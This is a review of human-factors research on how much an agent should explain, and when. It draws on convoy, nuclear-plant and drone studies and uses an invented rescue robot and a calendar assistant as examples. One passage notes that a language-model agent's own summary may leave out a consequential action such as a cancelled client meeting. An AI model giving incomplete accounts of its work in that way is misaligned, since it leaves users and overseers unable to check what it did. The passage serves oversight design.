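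The second experiment had another 60 participants, and their map now showed hazards on the agent's proposed route as well as on the planned one. The agent also gave more detailed reasons, listing every hazard on both routes and how much weight it had given each.

All three groups accepted fewer wrong proposals than their counterparts in the first experiment. The group that saw the age of the reports accepted the most, but the differences between the three were no longer significant. Wright (2016) compares the experiments in a dissertation, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, and concludes that people with the fuller map rejected more of the agent's proposals whatever reasons it gave.

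Many of those rejections were mistakes. People turned down between three and four of the 12 correct proposals, compared with about one in the first experiment. As a result, every group made fewer correct decisions on average than its counterpart with the poorer map, despite having more information about the route. The main change was that participants accepted fewer wrong proposals but rejected more correct ones.

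It is hard to tell why reasons stopped helping, because the second experiment changed two things at once. People knew more about the task, and they also had longer messages to read. Reasons may have become unnecessary or too long to use. There was also little room for improvement, because even people who weren't shown reasons accepted only one wrong proposal in six.

This experiment also produced the clearest sign that detail takes attention from other work. People who saw the age of the reports spotted 40 threats on average, while those who saw only reasons spotted 48, a difference that just missed statistical significance. People might well miss more threats in the field, because a real convoy would keep moving while they read. The simulation gave them up to 15 seconds to acknowledge a proposal and then paused until they had decided, so they could do much of their reading without missing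 anything on the cameras.

Workload and situation awareness again did not differ significantly overall. If anything, giving reasons made the work slightly easier. People given no reasons had wider pupils, often a sign of greater mental effort, than people given the plain reasons.

### What steady workload scores leave open

Workload scores are the main evidence against worrying about overload. Wright's are not unusual, since Verhagen and colleagues also found no sign that a rescue robot's announcements and reasons raised workload. Some more recent results show benefits. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), higher transparency improved accuracy, decision time and perceived workload. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information made decisions faster and lowered perceived workload, but it improved accuracy only when the system also recommended a decision.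 *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a 2022 review of 17 experiments, also found an overall trend towards benefit.

These results show that some additions to a display don't burden its user. A well-chosen item can save work, because the user no longer has to find the information or work it out. For example, a leader who sees "east stairs blocked" doesn't need to radio someone to ask.

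These experiments do not show that a person can absorb any amount of detail. Most added a few items that researchers had carefully selected and laid out, which is very different from showing a raw log. Workload questionnaires can also miss brief overload. Wright's participants filled theirs in once, after about an hour and a half of missions, so their overall ratings might not reflect a few overwhelming seconds.

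People can also keep their workload steady by reading less. If the leader in the invented search ignores the robot's log, they feel no busier but miss the warning about room 15. To detect overload, a designer therefore has to count missed items and wrong acceptances as well as ask people how hard they worked. In Wright's first experiment, the group with the most detailed messages reported less time pressure than the group given only reasons, but made more than twice as many wrong acceptances.

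### A price on detail

If detail has both benefits and drawbacks, it should be possible to calculate how much to give. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) borrow a method for this from information theory. They note that some earlier studies found that explanations raise workload, some found that they lower it, and others found little change.

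Call the full set of details X, the thing the person needs to know Y, and the message Z. The information bottleneck method looks for the message that maximises

I(Y;Z) − β · I(X;Z)

I(Y;Z) is the message's informativeness, or how much it reveals about what the person needs to know. I(X;Z) is its complexity, or how much of the original detail it preserves. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The number β sets the penalty for complexity, so raising it favours simpler messages.

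Suppose the invented robot has a gas sensor whose readings run from 1 to 8, all equally likely. People can enter a room safely when the reading is 4 or below, and the leader only needs to know whether to send someone in. In the table, β is 0.2.

| Message | Complexity in bits | Informativeness in bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact reading | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Safe to enter" or "not safe to enter" | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
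| "Odd reading" or "even reading" | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
| No message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact reading is no more useful than "safe" for deciding whether to enter, and the leader has to remember the limit to use it. The odd-or-even message is as simple as the best message but groups the readings in a way that is irrelevant to the decision. If β were above 1, the agent would do best to say nothing, which is sometimes right when the leader is in the middle of an emergency.

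The formula counts distinctions rather than words, so "7" is more complex than "not safe to enter", although it is quicker to read. The designer must also know Y before using the formula, which requires analyzing the leader's decisions.

To test whether these quantities correspond to anything people experience, Sanneman and colleagues ran two online experiments and analysed the answers of 45 people in each. In one, people had to plan a profitable route across a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1. They saw a map that grouped the squares into at most eight coloured regions instead of showing their exact values. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, while others grouped them by row or column, which made the maps just as complex but a poorer guide to the values. The other experiment attached the values to colours instead of places.

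The researchers scored each map by its distortion, the average squared error of the best possible guess at a value from the map. They chose distortion over informativeness because large errors raise it more than small ones. Participants ranked features of the task by value, planned a route and filled in a workload questionnaire.

People understood less when distortion was higher. The correlation between distortion and the accuracy of their rankings was −0.83 and −0.97 for the two sets of values used on the grid, and −0.47 and −0.40 for the two used with colours. The evidence that complexity increases workload is weaker. Reported workload rose with complexity in all four cases, but significantly in only one. The rise became significant in both experiments when the researchers pooled the data and allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others. Participants had no time limit and nothing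 else to do, so the results can't show how much complexity a rescue leader could cope with.

The relationship between distortion and understanding also tended to be stronger when values changed gradually than when they changed abruptly. In a damaged building, for example, heat often spreads gradually, so "the east side is too hot" may summarise dozens of readings well. Locked doors follow no such pattern, so a robot may have to list them one by one.

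### Where the detail appears

Unexpectedly, distortion in the colour experiment had no significant relationship with how well people planned their routes. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some people found the best route by luck, and that the layout may also have played a part. In the first experiment, the coloured regions appeared on the grid where people planned. In the colour experiment, the explanation was separate from the planning grid, so people had to transfer the information mentally.

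Experiments with professional operators raise the same question about layout. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) tested transparency with licensed crews in full-scale nuclear power plant simulators. The first two experiments covered automation of individual parts of the plant, such as controllers and interlocks, which prevent an action while conditions are unsafe. Crews performed better when this automation was made visible. In the third experiment, an automated system took over plant operations by carrying out procedures, and crews did not perform better when dedicated displays showed what it was doing.

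Because the third experiment changed the automation as well as the display, it can't show whether the problem was that operators had to look away from the plant to use the separate displays. An operator supervising an interlock mostly needs to know whether it is active, while one supervising an agent that runs a whole procedure needs to know why it chose this step, what comes next and whether it is still pursuing the right goal. Perhaps no display of ordinary size would have made that easy. Skraaning and Jamieson advise only caution in extending the transparency principle to agents. Showing the same agent's activity on the main display for some crews and on a separate one for others would isolate the effect of layout.

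Even so, their results deserve more weight than most in this field because the participants were qualified to do the job and worked in a realistic control room. A display that works for students supervising a simulated convoy may not work for a crew running a plant.

### People who gain nothing

Average results can also hide the fact that extra information doesn't help some people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people chose which of several simulated uninhabited vehicles to send on a mission. An automated adviser with no, medium or high transparency recommended one. The researchers also assessed each person's attention control, which they treat as a measure of how much information someone can process.

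More transparency led people with higher attention control to use the advice more accurately, but it did not benefit people with lower attention control. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that designers account for this difference, and that organisations may want to consider it when selecting and training operators.

Wright's convoy experiments give only partial evidence of such differences. In the first, people who said they were good at controlling their attention did not choose better routes than others, whichever version of the agent they had. People who were good at mentally rotating objects did choose better routes than others when the agent gave plain reasons, but a direct test of whether they gained more from the reasons was not significant. In the second experiment, people with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong proposals, though working memory explained only about 8% of the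 variation.

A rescue leader who copes well with a detailed display in training may be tired, frightened or interrupted when they need it. In Wright's second experiment, people who had slept less the night before reported more time pressure. It would be sensible to design the standard message for a leader under strain and make further detail available to anyone who can use it, rather than base the design on what the most capable users would like to see.

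### Fitting the message to the leader's time

In the invented search, the robot's log could become a message like this: "Next: room 14. I heard a voice near its door, but it may have come from room 15. I will arrive in 90 seconds." The message contains the action, the reason, the main doubt and the timing. It has 24 words and takes 6 seconds to read, which leaves the leader 14 seconds to think or ask for more.

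Three techniques help produce such a message. Abstraction replaces many details with one statement about what they mean for the decision. In an earlier study that Sanneman and colleagues cite, handwritten abstractions balanced workload and understanding better than other ways of explaining an agent's goals. Layering lets people open the remaining detail if they want it. Integration puts information on a display they already watch. The table applies all three techniques.

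| Where the leader finds it | Content | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| On the map that also shows the four searchers | Robot's position, route and next room | A glance |
| In the message with each proposal | Action, reason, main doubt and arrival time, in 24 words | 6 seconds |
| Behind a button | Voice recording, rooms the robot considered and why it ruled them out, in up to 50 words of text | About 12 seconds, plus any listening |
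| In the archive, after the search | The 600-word log | 150 seconds |

A weakness of layering is that people open a second layer only when something in the first makes them curious, and opening it takes effort, especially in thick gloves. If the doubt about room 15 were behind the button, a leader who trusted the robot would probably never see it. Anything that could reverse the decision therefore belongs in the first message, even if it makes the wording untidy.

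Abstraction can also mislead. "Room 14 searched" is a good summary if the robot covered the whole room, but a dangerous one if rubble kept the robot out of the far half. The designer has to decide in advance what counts as searched and give the robot a more detailed phrase, such as "room 14 half searched, far side blocked", to use when the simple one would be false.

When an item is ambiguous rather than long, the robot can say what follows from it. For example, if the age of a recording matters, the robot can say, "The voice was 70 seconds ago, so the person may have moved." If nobody can say what follows from an item, it should probably be left out of the message. A confidence figure with no stated implication is a borderline case. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, showing people an automated aid's confidence estimates alongside its recommendations on collision problems did not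 improve their performance. Such figures slightly helped participants in Behzad and colleagues' study, but those participants learned after each case whether they had been right.

Integration also has limits. If the map shows the robot's planned route, past route, sensor range and uncertainty, the map itself becomes crowded, and the leader may lose sight of a searcher on it.

### Reading what a software agent did

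Software agents produce logs far longer than the robot's 600 words. An agent that works for an afternoon may record every file it opened, every command it ran, every error and all its reasoning. None of the experiments above tested such logs, so applying their lessons here involves some guesswork. A user who returns after lunch may have ten minutes to read the log instead of 20 seconds, but has hours of activity to review at once, and the agent may already have carried out the actions that matter.

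Suppose the assistant that reorganises a busy week keeps a log with 400 entries. Of these, 330 record it reading a calendar or an email, 45 record it recovering from an error, and 24 record appointments it has moved. The remaining entry records an email it sent to a client to cancel a meeting. Someone who scrolls through the log sees mostly harmless reading, with the email to the client somewhere in the middle.

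A summary of these entries is more useful if it groups them by consequence, as in "Moved 24 appointments. Cancelled Thursday's meeting with a client, by email." The user can read that in three seconds and know what to ask about. Grouping by tool ("310 calendar operations, 90 email operations") would be short but nearly useless, much like Sanneman's maps that grouped squares by column. The summary can leave out errors if the agent recovered from them fully. But if an error left one person's calendar unread, the summary has to include that, because some of the moved appointments may now clash with that person's plans.

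Each line of the summary can then open the entries it is based on. Mirsky and colleagues suggested in 2026 that interfaces keep such links from claims to evidence. The summary could also be integrated with the user's own calendar, which could mark the moved appointments and show where each one used to be. The user could check them there more easily than by comparing 24 lines of text with a calendar in another window.

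A summary written by the language model that did the work may be fluent and still leave out the cancelled meeting, just as the model's stated reasons may leave out a hint that influenced it. Ordinary software can instead build the summary from the log by fixed rules, for example by listing everything the agent sent to other people, deleted, bought or made public. The model can then improve the wording, provided it can't remove any items.

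Fixed rules catch only the problems someone thought to list. Each of the 24 moved appointments may be harmless by itself, but together they leave the user without a break on Wednesday. Spot checks of the full log can help catch problems that occur often. If the assistant misread something in one entry out of ten, a random sample of 20 entries would have about an 88% chance of including a misreading. The same sample would have only a 5% chance of including the email to the client, so rare and serious actions still need their own rules.

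The full log should be kept, however much is cut from the explanation shown to the user. An engineer who wants to know why the assistant cancelled the meeting needs the low-level details that the user was right to skip: the order of events, the exact text the assistant read, and the steps it took in between.

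## Deciding when to tell it

A short, useful message can still come at the wrong moment. Suppose the robot in the hypothetical search must tell the rescue leader that it detects voices poorly through concrete. If the leader hears this before the search, they can plan to post a listener in the basement. If they hear it while a searcher is reporting a casualty, they may miss one of the two messages. If they hear it after the search, they can use it only for the next building.

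Timing is therefore a separate choice from content. The National Academies committee lists it as an open research question, asking what information people should get before the agent acts, while it acts, and in a later review.

### During the task or outside it

Endsley argues for informing people during the task because learning systems update frequently, which leaves people with outdated mental models. They can't predict from memory what the agent will do, so they have to see it. Endsley wants this information built into the interface they already use and shown throughout the work. In *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley adds that displays of the present and near future best support situation awareness, while explanations mostly cover past events and help people build mental models.

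Christopher Miller, a human-factors researcher (not the Tim Miller who studied what people expect of explanations), disagrees, arguing that an agent saves people work because they no longer have to follow everything it does. If it discloses everything during the task and they read it, the saving disappears. The National Academies committee cites him for the view that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to evaluate an AI system as it works. They should instead learn about it in training, planning and briefings, or in a debriefing afterwards.

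In the invented search, suppose the leader needs 60 seconds to choose a room without the robot. Reading and considering the robot's short proposal takes 20 seconds, so the robot saves 40 seconds. Reading its full log would take 150 seconds, so the leader would be better off working alone.

But Endsley doesn't ask for the log, and Miller's argument is much weaker against a dot on a map than against full disclosure. Both researchers would leave most explanation until people have time for it. They disagree about how much people can learn in advance and then do without during the task. An experiment by Kunze and colleagues (2019), which the committee cites, partly supports each position. Information about a system's uncertainty helped people take over from it but also raised their workload.

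Miller's position on giving reasons is stronger under time pressure. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that greater transparency has not appeared to offset the harm that high time pressure does to people's use of automated advice. A busy leader still needs to know that the robot has changed course. Some decisions in an emergency are also slow. A leader considering whether to send the robot into a gas-filled wing for 20 minutes may have time for a full explanation first.

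New situations support Endsley's position, because a briefing can cover only what someone foresaw. It should mention the robot's trouble with concrete, but it can't include a floor that collapsed ten minutes ago. Her point about frequent updates is weaker if the robot changes only between missions, because the next briefing can describe the change. It is much stronger for an agent that learns during the work.

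Reversibility matters because a debriefing comes too late to prevent anything. The robot can wait until then to report that it searched two empty rooms in a poor order. But forcing open a door could let smoke through, so the leader has to know about it beforehand, however busy they are, unless they had already told the robot in the briefing not to force doors.

### Waiting to be asked

An agent that informs people during the task also needs a rule for starting each exchange. If it volunteers information, the leader can learn of a problem they didn't suspect, but the message may interrupt something more important. If it waits for a question, the leader picks the moment but has to realise there is something to ask.

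*Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of delivering an agent's explanation in a simulation with several vehicles. One group had to step through the explanation in a fixed order, while the other could request the parts they wanted. The group that could choose trusted the system more and performed as well or at times better. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, this group asked for the information on 68% of trials and decided faster, with similar accuracy.

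This is good evidence against making people page through a whole explanation. It is weaker evidence for waiting to be asked, because the alternative was a fixed sequence, and people who can skip parts of one will finish sooner. A display that showed everyone the most important part might have done as well. The extra trust is also hard to interpret without knowing whether people relied on the agent more when it was right or more in general.

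### Letting people set the level

Tatasciore and colleagues made the comparison with fixed displays. They expected people to read extra information more thoroughly when they had chosen to see it, since people attend to what they think is worth having. Each of the 73 students completed 150 missions, choosing which of two uninhabited vehicles to send. Which vehicle was better depended on travel time, fuel, how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain along the route. An automated adviser recommended a vehicle and was right 80% of the time.

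The low-transparency display showed how heavily the adviser weighted each factor. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle it rated higher on each factor and how it had calculated the scores, which made its errors visible. If it had left out the rain, for example, the rain symbol was missing from its graph. Participants had 50 missions with each display, and for the remaining 50 they chose the display themselves after a six-second preview of the mission.

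Participants chose the fuller display on 39% of the missions where they could choose, although it added no waiting time and little clutter. Twelve people never chose it and four always did. Having the choice did not make them significantly better at telling right advice from wrong than either fixed display did. They also rated their workload higher after the missions with a choice, perhaps because choosing was itself a small task.

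A second experiment with 88 other students removed the preview and gave each display its own block of missions. In the block with a choice, students started with the simple display and could press a button for the fuller one, which they did on 43% of missions. Having the choice again did not improve accuracy, but this time it did not raise workload. Students trusted the adviser more when they had the choice than when they were limited to the simple display.

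The fixed high-transparency display did not significantly improve this accuracy either, so people may have had little to gain from choosing it. Tatasciore and colleagues think this explains the first experiment better than the second, whose results were closer to those of their earlier experiments. When they combined both with four earlier experiments, the high-transparency display did improve accuracy, because it led people to accept correct advice more often. It did not help them reject wrong advice. The participants were also novices with no other work to do, and experts might choose better.

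In the first experiment, people tended to choose the fuller display for missions they found harder. They rated those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty, compared with 3.9 for the others. But an adviser can also be wrong about a mission that looks easy. The adviser in these experiments made ten errors in each block of 50 missions. People opened the fuller display 41% of the time on average across both experiments. At that rate, if the errors had been spread evenly across missions, a person would have seen the details behind about four of the ten.

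The stakes did not significantly affect how often people opened the fuller display. They opened it on 40% of the missions marked high-risk and 37% of those marked low-risk, even though a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost them more of their bonus. Losing a few dollars is a poor proxy for losing a life, but the result gives designers no reason to assume that people will ask for more detail when the stakes are higher.

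*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019) found that operators did better with a preassigned level of automation than when they chose the level, and it warns that the control people want may not be the control they need. The study varied how much the machine did rather than how much it disclosed, so it supports the same caution about disclosure only by analogy.

### Letting the agent set the level

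If people don't always choose well, the agent could choose for them. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020), Akash, McMahon and colleagues built a controller that estimates a person's trust and workload and adjusts transparency accordingly.

They tested it in an online game. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission as fast as they could, and chose light or heavy armour before each one. A search in light armour took 3 seconds, but gunmen in the building added a 20-second injury penalty. Heavy armour always took 7 seconds. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time. At low transparency, it reported whether it had found gunmen. Medium transparency added a bar showing the level of danger it had sensed, and high transparency added seven thermal images from inside.

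The controller uses a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when some of the relevant facts are hidden, in this case facts about the participant's mental state.

| Part of the model | What it contains |
|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) |
| Actions | The recommendation, whether the previous one was right, and the level of transparency. The controller can choose only the last |
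| Observations | Whether the person followed the recommendation, and how long they took to decide |
| Reward | Minus the seconds lost to searching and injury, and minus the seconds spent deciding |

Akash and colleagues estimated the model's probabilities from 196 people who had played at all three levels. After each decision, the controller updates its belief b that the person is in a given state:

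b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ<sub>s</sub> P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the new state s′ from the old belief and the action a. The first factor then corrects this prediction using the observation o. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance that trust is high, and the person then refuses the recommendation. In the fitted model, the probability of refusal is 2.1% when trust is high and 99.7% when it is low, so the refusal lowers the chance of high trust from 80% to about 8%.

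The controller then picks the transparency level with the highest expected reward over the coming decisions. The reward has two parts:

R = ζR<sub>decision</sub> + (1 − ζ)R<sub>time</sub>

A second lost through the choice of armour counts as much as a second spent thinking when ζ is 0.5, and 19 times as much when ζ is 0.95.

Too much trust is dangerous in this game because there is a 30% chance of gunmen even when the robot recommends light armour. Following that advice takes 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while refusing it takes 7. Someone with only the recommendation should therefore always wear heavy armour, and light armour makes sense only with better evidence that the building is empty.

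The controller's choices fit this reasoning. With ζ at 0.5, it never used high transparency, because the images took too long to study. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed the images when it estimated a probability near 1 that trust was high, so that people would check before following a wrong recommendation.

Akash and colleagues then tested the controller on two new groups, of 100 and 97 people after exclusions. Among the fixed displays, high transparency had produced the best but slowest decisions. The controller's results fell between those of fixed low and fixed high transparency on both measures, whatever the value of ζ. With ζ at 0.91, it produced better but slower decisions than fixed medium transparency. The controller lets a designer trade accuracy for speed, which Akash and colleagues describe as optimising performance, but no version beat the best fixed display on both measures.

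The way the model estimates trust and workload is also a problem outside the game. It treats a refusal as a sign of low trust, although a person who refuses wrong advice may have the right amount of trust. It treats a quick answer as a sign of low workload, but the leader in the invented search might answer "yes" in one second because three people are calling at once. The controller would then wrongly estimate the leader's workload as low.

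Changing the display from one decision to the next may cause problems of its own. Akash and colleagues fitted their model to missions with a constant level and acknowledge that it leaves out the effect of rapid changes. Tatasciore and colleagues suspect that mixing simple and full displays in their first experiment stopped people from developing a routine for reading the full ones. An agent can adapt with less guesswork by using facts it can observe. For example, the rescue robot in Verhagen and colleagues' 2022 experiment needed only a clock to drop its less important messages when five minutes remained.

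### When an agent asks for permission

Approval requests differ from other messages because they demand an answer. They matter most for software agents built on language models, which may have dozens of chances in an afternoon to stop and ask. According to Mirsky and colleagues, an agent can act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or hand back control, and it has to allow for slow replies and for actions already under way. They warn that repeated requests burden users and that asking achieves little when the person lacks the context, time or expertise to judge. Their position paper does not measure how quickly people start approving requests without reading them.

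They recommend weighing the cost of an interruption against the value of the answer. A simple version of that rule is to ask when

q × p × L > c

where p is the chance that the user would object, L is the loss if the agent goes ahead anyway, q is the chance that the user reads the request carefully enough to object, and c is the cost of the interruption. Take the hypothetical assistant that is reorganising its user's week. Suppose each interruption costs two minutes and the user reads nine requests in ten carefully.

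| Action | Chance the user objects | Loss if it goes ahead | Average loss that asking prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a routine appointment | 5% | 10 minutes | 27 seconds |
| Cancel a client meeting | 20% | 5 hours | 54 minutes |

The assistant should move the appointment and report the change later, but ask about the client. Asking separately about each of 24 appointments would take 48 minutes of the user's time to prevent losses of about 11 minutes.

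Needless requests could also lower q. If the user is approving requests automatically by the twentieth and reads only one in ten, asking about the client meeting prevents an average loss of 6 minutes instead of 54. The log would show that the user approved the cancellation, even if they hadn't read the request. Adding approval requests to be safe may therefore make the important ones less effective.

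L depends partly on whether the action can be undone. An assistant can restore an appointment, but it can't unsend an email. Mirsky and colleagues also want such rules to account for whether the person is available. If the user is on a flight, the assistant can hold the email to the client and carry on with the rest of the week. But if the meeting starts in an hour, the client will turn up if the email is held, so the designer has to decide in advance what the assistant should do when the user doesn't reply.

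The wording of a request affects q. "Allow access to email?" gives the user no basis for deciding. "Cancel Thursday's client meeting? It clashes with your flight" states the consequence and the reason, so the user can answer in seconds without opening the log.

### Ten messages from the invented robot

The table gives a time and a delivery rule for each of ten messages from the invented robot. It leaves out the robot's position and route because the leader's map shows them throughout.

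| When | Message | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | "I detect voices poorly through concrete." | Robot volunteers it |
| Briefing | "Since my last update, I make more mistakes in offices and fewer in basements." | Robot volunteers it |
| Briefing | "Shall I report every empty room, or only finished floors?" | Leader sets the level, and can change it later |
| Search | "Next: room 14. I heard a voice near its door, but it may have come from room 15. I will arrive in 90 seconds." | Robot volunteers it with each proposal |
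| Search | "I ruled out room 9 because its heat reading was faint." | Leader asks |
| Search | "I can't reach room 14. Stop the stretcher team." | Robot interrupts at once |
| Search | "May I force the door of room 9? Smoke may enter the corridor." | Robot interrupts and waits for approval |
| Search | "Second floor finished. Nobody found." | Robot adapts, holding it until the leader's radio is free |
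| Debriefing | "Six of my thirty proposals were wrong, four of them in the basement." | Robot volunteers it |
| Debriefing | The sensor record behind one wrong proposal | Leader asks |

Only two of the ten messages may interrupt the leader. One is about people already acting on an outdated plan, and the other is about an action that nobody can undo. The leader sets the level only for routine reports, where a poor choice would do little damage.

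Because the briefing covered the concrete, the leader can treat a basement proposal with suspicion without reading a warning each time. But a briefing about weaknesses can also make people too cautious, as the documentation did in Bowers and colleagues' study, so the robot should mention where it does well too.

A message can go out of date while the robot holds it. Suppose the robot waits to report that the second floor is empty because the leader is on the radio for ten minutes. A searcher may find someone there before the report is sent. The robot has to check a held message against the latest information before sending it. It should also replace old reports with new ones, or the leader will get five messages at once after putting down the radio.

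## Testing whether situation awareness has improved

People may not take in a message even when it is well timed, and team performance doesn't reliably show whether they did. A rescue leader who accepts a robot's correct proposals without understanding them will search the same rooms as one who understands the robot's reasons, and the two will differ only once the robot makes a mistake. Researchers therefore measure situation awareness separately, by pausing the task to ask questions, asking questions during the task, or having people rate their own awareness.

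### Stopping the task to ask

The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley published in 1988. It needs a simulation and has four steps:

1. The researcher writes questions about what people need to know, covering perception, comprehension and projection.
2. At moments that participants can't predict, the researcher freezes the simulation and blanks the displays.
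3. Participants answer from memory, and then the simulation continues.
4. The researcher scores the answers against the simulation's record of the moment it stopped.

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used this method with army pilots. They scored answers to fixed-option questions as right or wrong, and numerical answers by their distance from the true value. Partial credit makes sense for numbers because if the robot in the hypothetical search is 90 seconds from room 14, a leader who says 80 seconds knows more than one who says five minutes.

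Guessing inflates the scores. With four rooms to choose from, a leader who knows nothing will be right 25% of the time. A score of 50% therefore suggests that the leader knew only about a third of the answers: (0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.33.

SAGAT requires people to answer from memory, which is stricter than some work requires. A leader who can't recall which room the robot is in, but could find it on the map in a second, gets no credit. The questions can also change what people pay attention to. A leader who has been asked twice about the robot's battery may start watching it. Researchers can limit this effect by drawing questions from a large pool. They still need a simulation, because they can't pause a real fire to ask the questions.

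### Asking while the work goes on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), which Durso and colleagues developed for air traffic control, leaves the task running and the displays visible. The researcher asks whether the person is ready for a question. Once the person accepts, the researcher asks the question and times the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the person knew the answer or knew where to find it. The delay before accepting is a rough sign of how busy the person is.

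The time to accept a question and the time to answer it need to be measured separately. Suppose one leader takes 15 seconds to accept a question about the robot's position and 3 seconds to answer it. Another accepts in 1 second but searches the map for 12 seconds before answering. If timing starts at the first call, the second leader looks better informed (13 seconds against 18), but the first took longer only because they were busier.

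SPAM suits live exercises, because a researcher can ask the questions by radio. But every question takes attention away from the work, and some hint at what the leader has missed. For example, "Is the robot still moving?" may prompt the leader to look at a robot that stopped a minute ago. A slow answer is also hard to interpret, because the leader may not have known, or may have known and checked before speaking.

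### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper. After the task, people rate how much it demanded of their attention (D), how much attention they had to give (S), and how well they understood the situation (U). The usual score is

SART = U − (D − S)

Vogl and colleagues match these three parts to perception, comprehension and projection, but the match is poor. People can say how demanding a task was without being able to predict what will happen next. The formula also mixes knowledge with workload. On scales from 1 to 7, a leader who reports an understanding of 6, a demand of 6 and a supply of 4 scores 4. A second leader, in a quieter building, reports a lower understanding of 4 but scores 7, because they report a demand of 2 and a supply of 5.

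A more basic problem is that people can't report what they have failed to notice. A leader who wrongly believes that the robot is in room 14 has no reason to give a low rating. One study of a pilot planning missions for helicopters and drones used both methods, and transparency improved the SAGAT scores but not the SART ratings. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir review this study in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* and suggest that SART may indicate people's confidence in their awareness more than their awareness. SART can't replace the SAGAT questions, but it would then be worth collecting alongside them, because a confident leader with wrong answers is in more danger than a doubtful one.

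### Questions about the building, questions about the robot

Even a good method gives misleading results if the questions are wrong. A leader may know the building thoroughly but the robot hardly at all, and a single combined score would hide the difference, so the researcher needs separate questions about each. A questionnaire before or after the mission can test the leader's mental model of the robot, but testing situation awareness requires questions during the mission.

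The table gives questions to ask during the invented search.

| Level | About the search | About the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which stairs are blocked? | Which room is it heading for? |
| Comprehension | Why have the searchers left the east wing? | Why did it choose room 14 over room 15? |
| Projection | Which corridor will fill with smoke first? | Where will it go if room 14 is empty? |

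The last question tests whether the leader can work out what the robot will do, because the answer isn't shown on any display. Asking when the robot will reach room 14 wouldn't test this, because the robot's messages give the arrival time.

Two of the questions published by Vogl and colleagues show how hard it is to test situation awareness well. For comprehension, they asked the pilots "Which tasks were automated at any point over the previous round?" In half of the sessions the pilots had switched the automation on and off themselves, so they could answer by remembering their own actions. For projection, they asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating. These requests came every 30 seconds whatever the automation did, so a pilot could answer correctly without knowing what the automation would do next.

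A researcher can easily score predictions of an agent's next action by resuming the simulation and seeing what the agent does. Software agents built on language models are convenient to test this way because a researcher can pause one before it acts and ask its user what it is about to do.

Overall accuracy can mislead when the researcher tests whether a leader can predict the robot's failures. Suppose the researcher freezes the invented search after each of 100 proposals and asks the leader whether the proposal is right. A leader who always says yes scores 80%, because the robot is right 80 times, but foresees none of the 20 failures. Another leader foresees 12 of the failures but also doubts 16 of the 80 right proposals. This leader scores only 76%, despite knowing more about when the robot fails. The researcher should therefore report both the share of failures that the leader foresaw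 (60% for the second leader) and the share of successes that the leader doubted (20%). Both figures are zero for the leader who always says yes.

### What 17 studies found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir searched for peer-reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work, published between 2000 and the start of 2021. They kept 17 studies from 1,714 search results. The oldest was from 2014, and about half were military. The table groups the results by the participants' task.

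| Participants' task | Studies | Situation awareness | Workload | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge an agent's proposals | 6 | One study only, with conflicting results | No change | Usually better decisions, with mixed effects on speed |
| Supervise an agent and step in | 5 | Better or unchanged | Usually lower, higher in one study | Usually better |
| Only watch | 6 | Mixed | Mixed | Very little data |

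Only nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness, and the evidence is thinnest where designers most need it. The hypothetical leader's main job is judging proposals, but just one study measured awareness in that kind of task, and its SAGAT and SART results disagreed. The better decisions reported for these tasks are encouraging, but a display can improve decisions by making an error obvious, without helping people know what the agent will do next.

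The clearest gains in awareness came when people supervised an agent and could intervene. In two studies of drones, operators were more aware when the display showed how each drone's flight path had changed, or when the drone told them in plain language what it could and couldn't do. Results were weaker when people only watched. *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems* (Van de Merwe, 2023) cites Endsley's point that transparency has limited effect when people have no means of control. This may partly explain the weaker results, since people have little reason to follow a machine closely if they can't act on what they learn.

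Only two studies found that transparency increased workload. In one, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols. In the other, the increase came mostly from the questionnaire's item on physical effort, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

The average quality of this evidence is modest. Twelve studies used students or other people without professional experience of the task. Only four used people with relevant experience, of which one used nuclear operators, one used airline pilots and two used ordinary drivers. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The reporting was too uneven for the reviewers to combine the results statistically, so "usually better" in the table refers to how often the studies found a benefit, not how large it was.

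### Professional navigators

The same group then ran its own experiment on ships that steer themselves around other traffic, starting with a task analysis. According to the doctoral thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what a supervisor would need to know, and developed the displays in workshops with five. *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* describes the intended setting as a remote control position from which people monitor such ships and take over when necessary.

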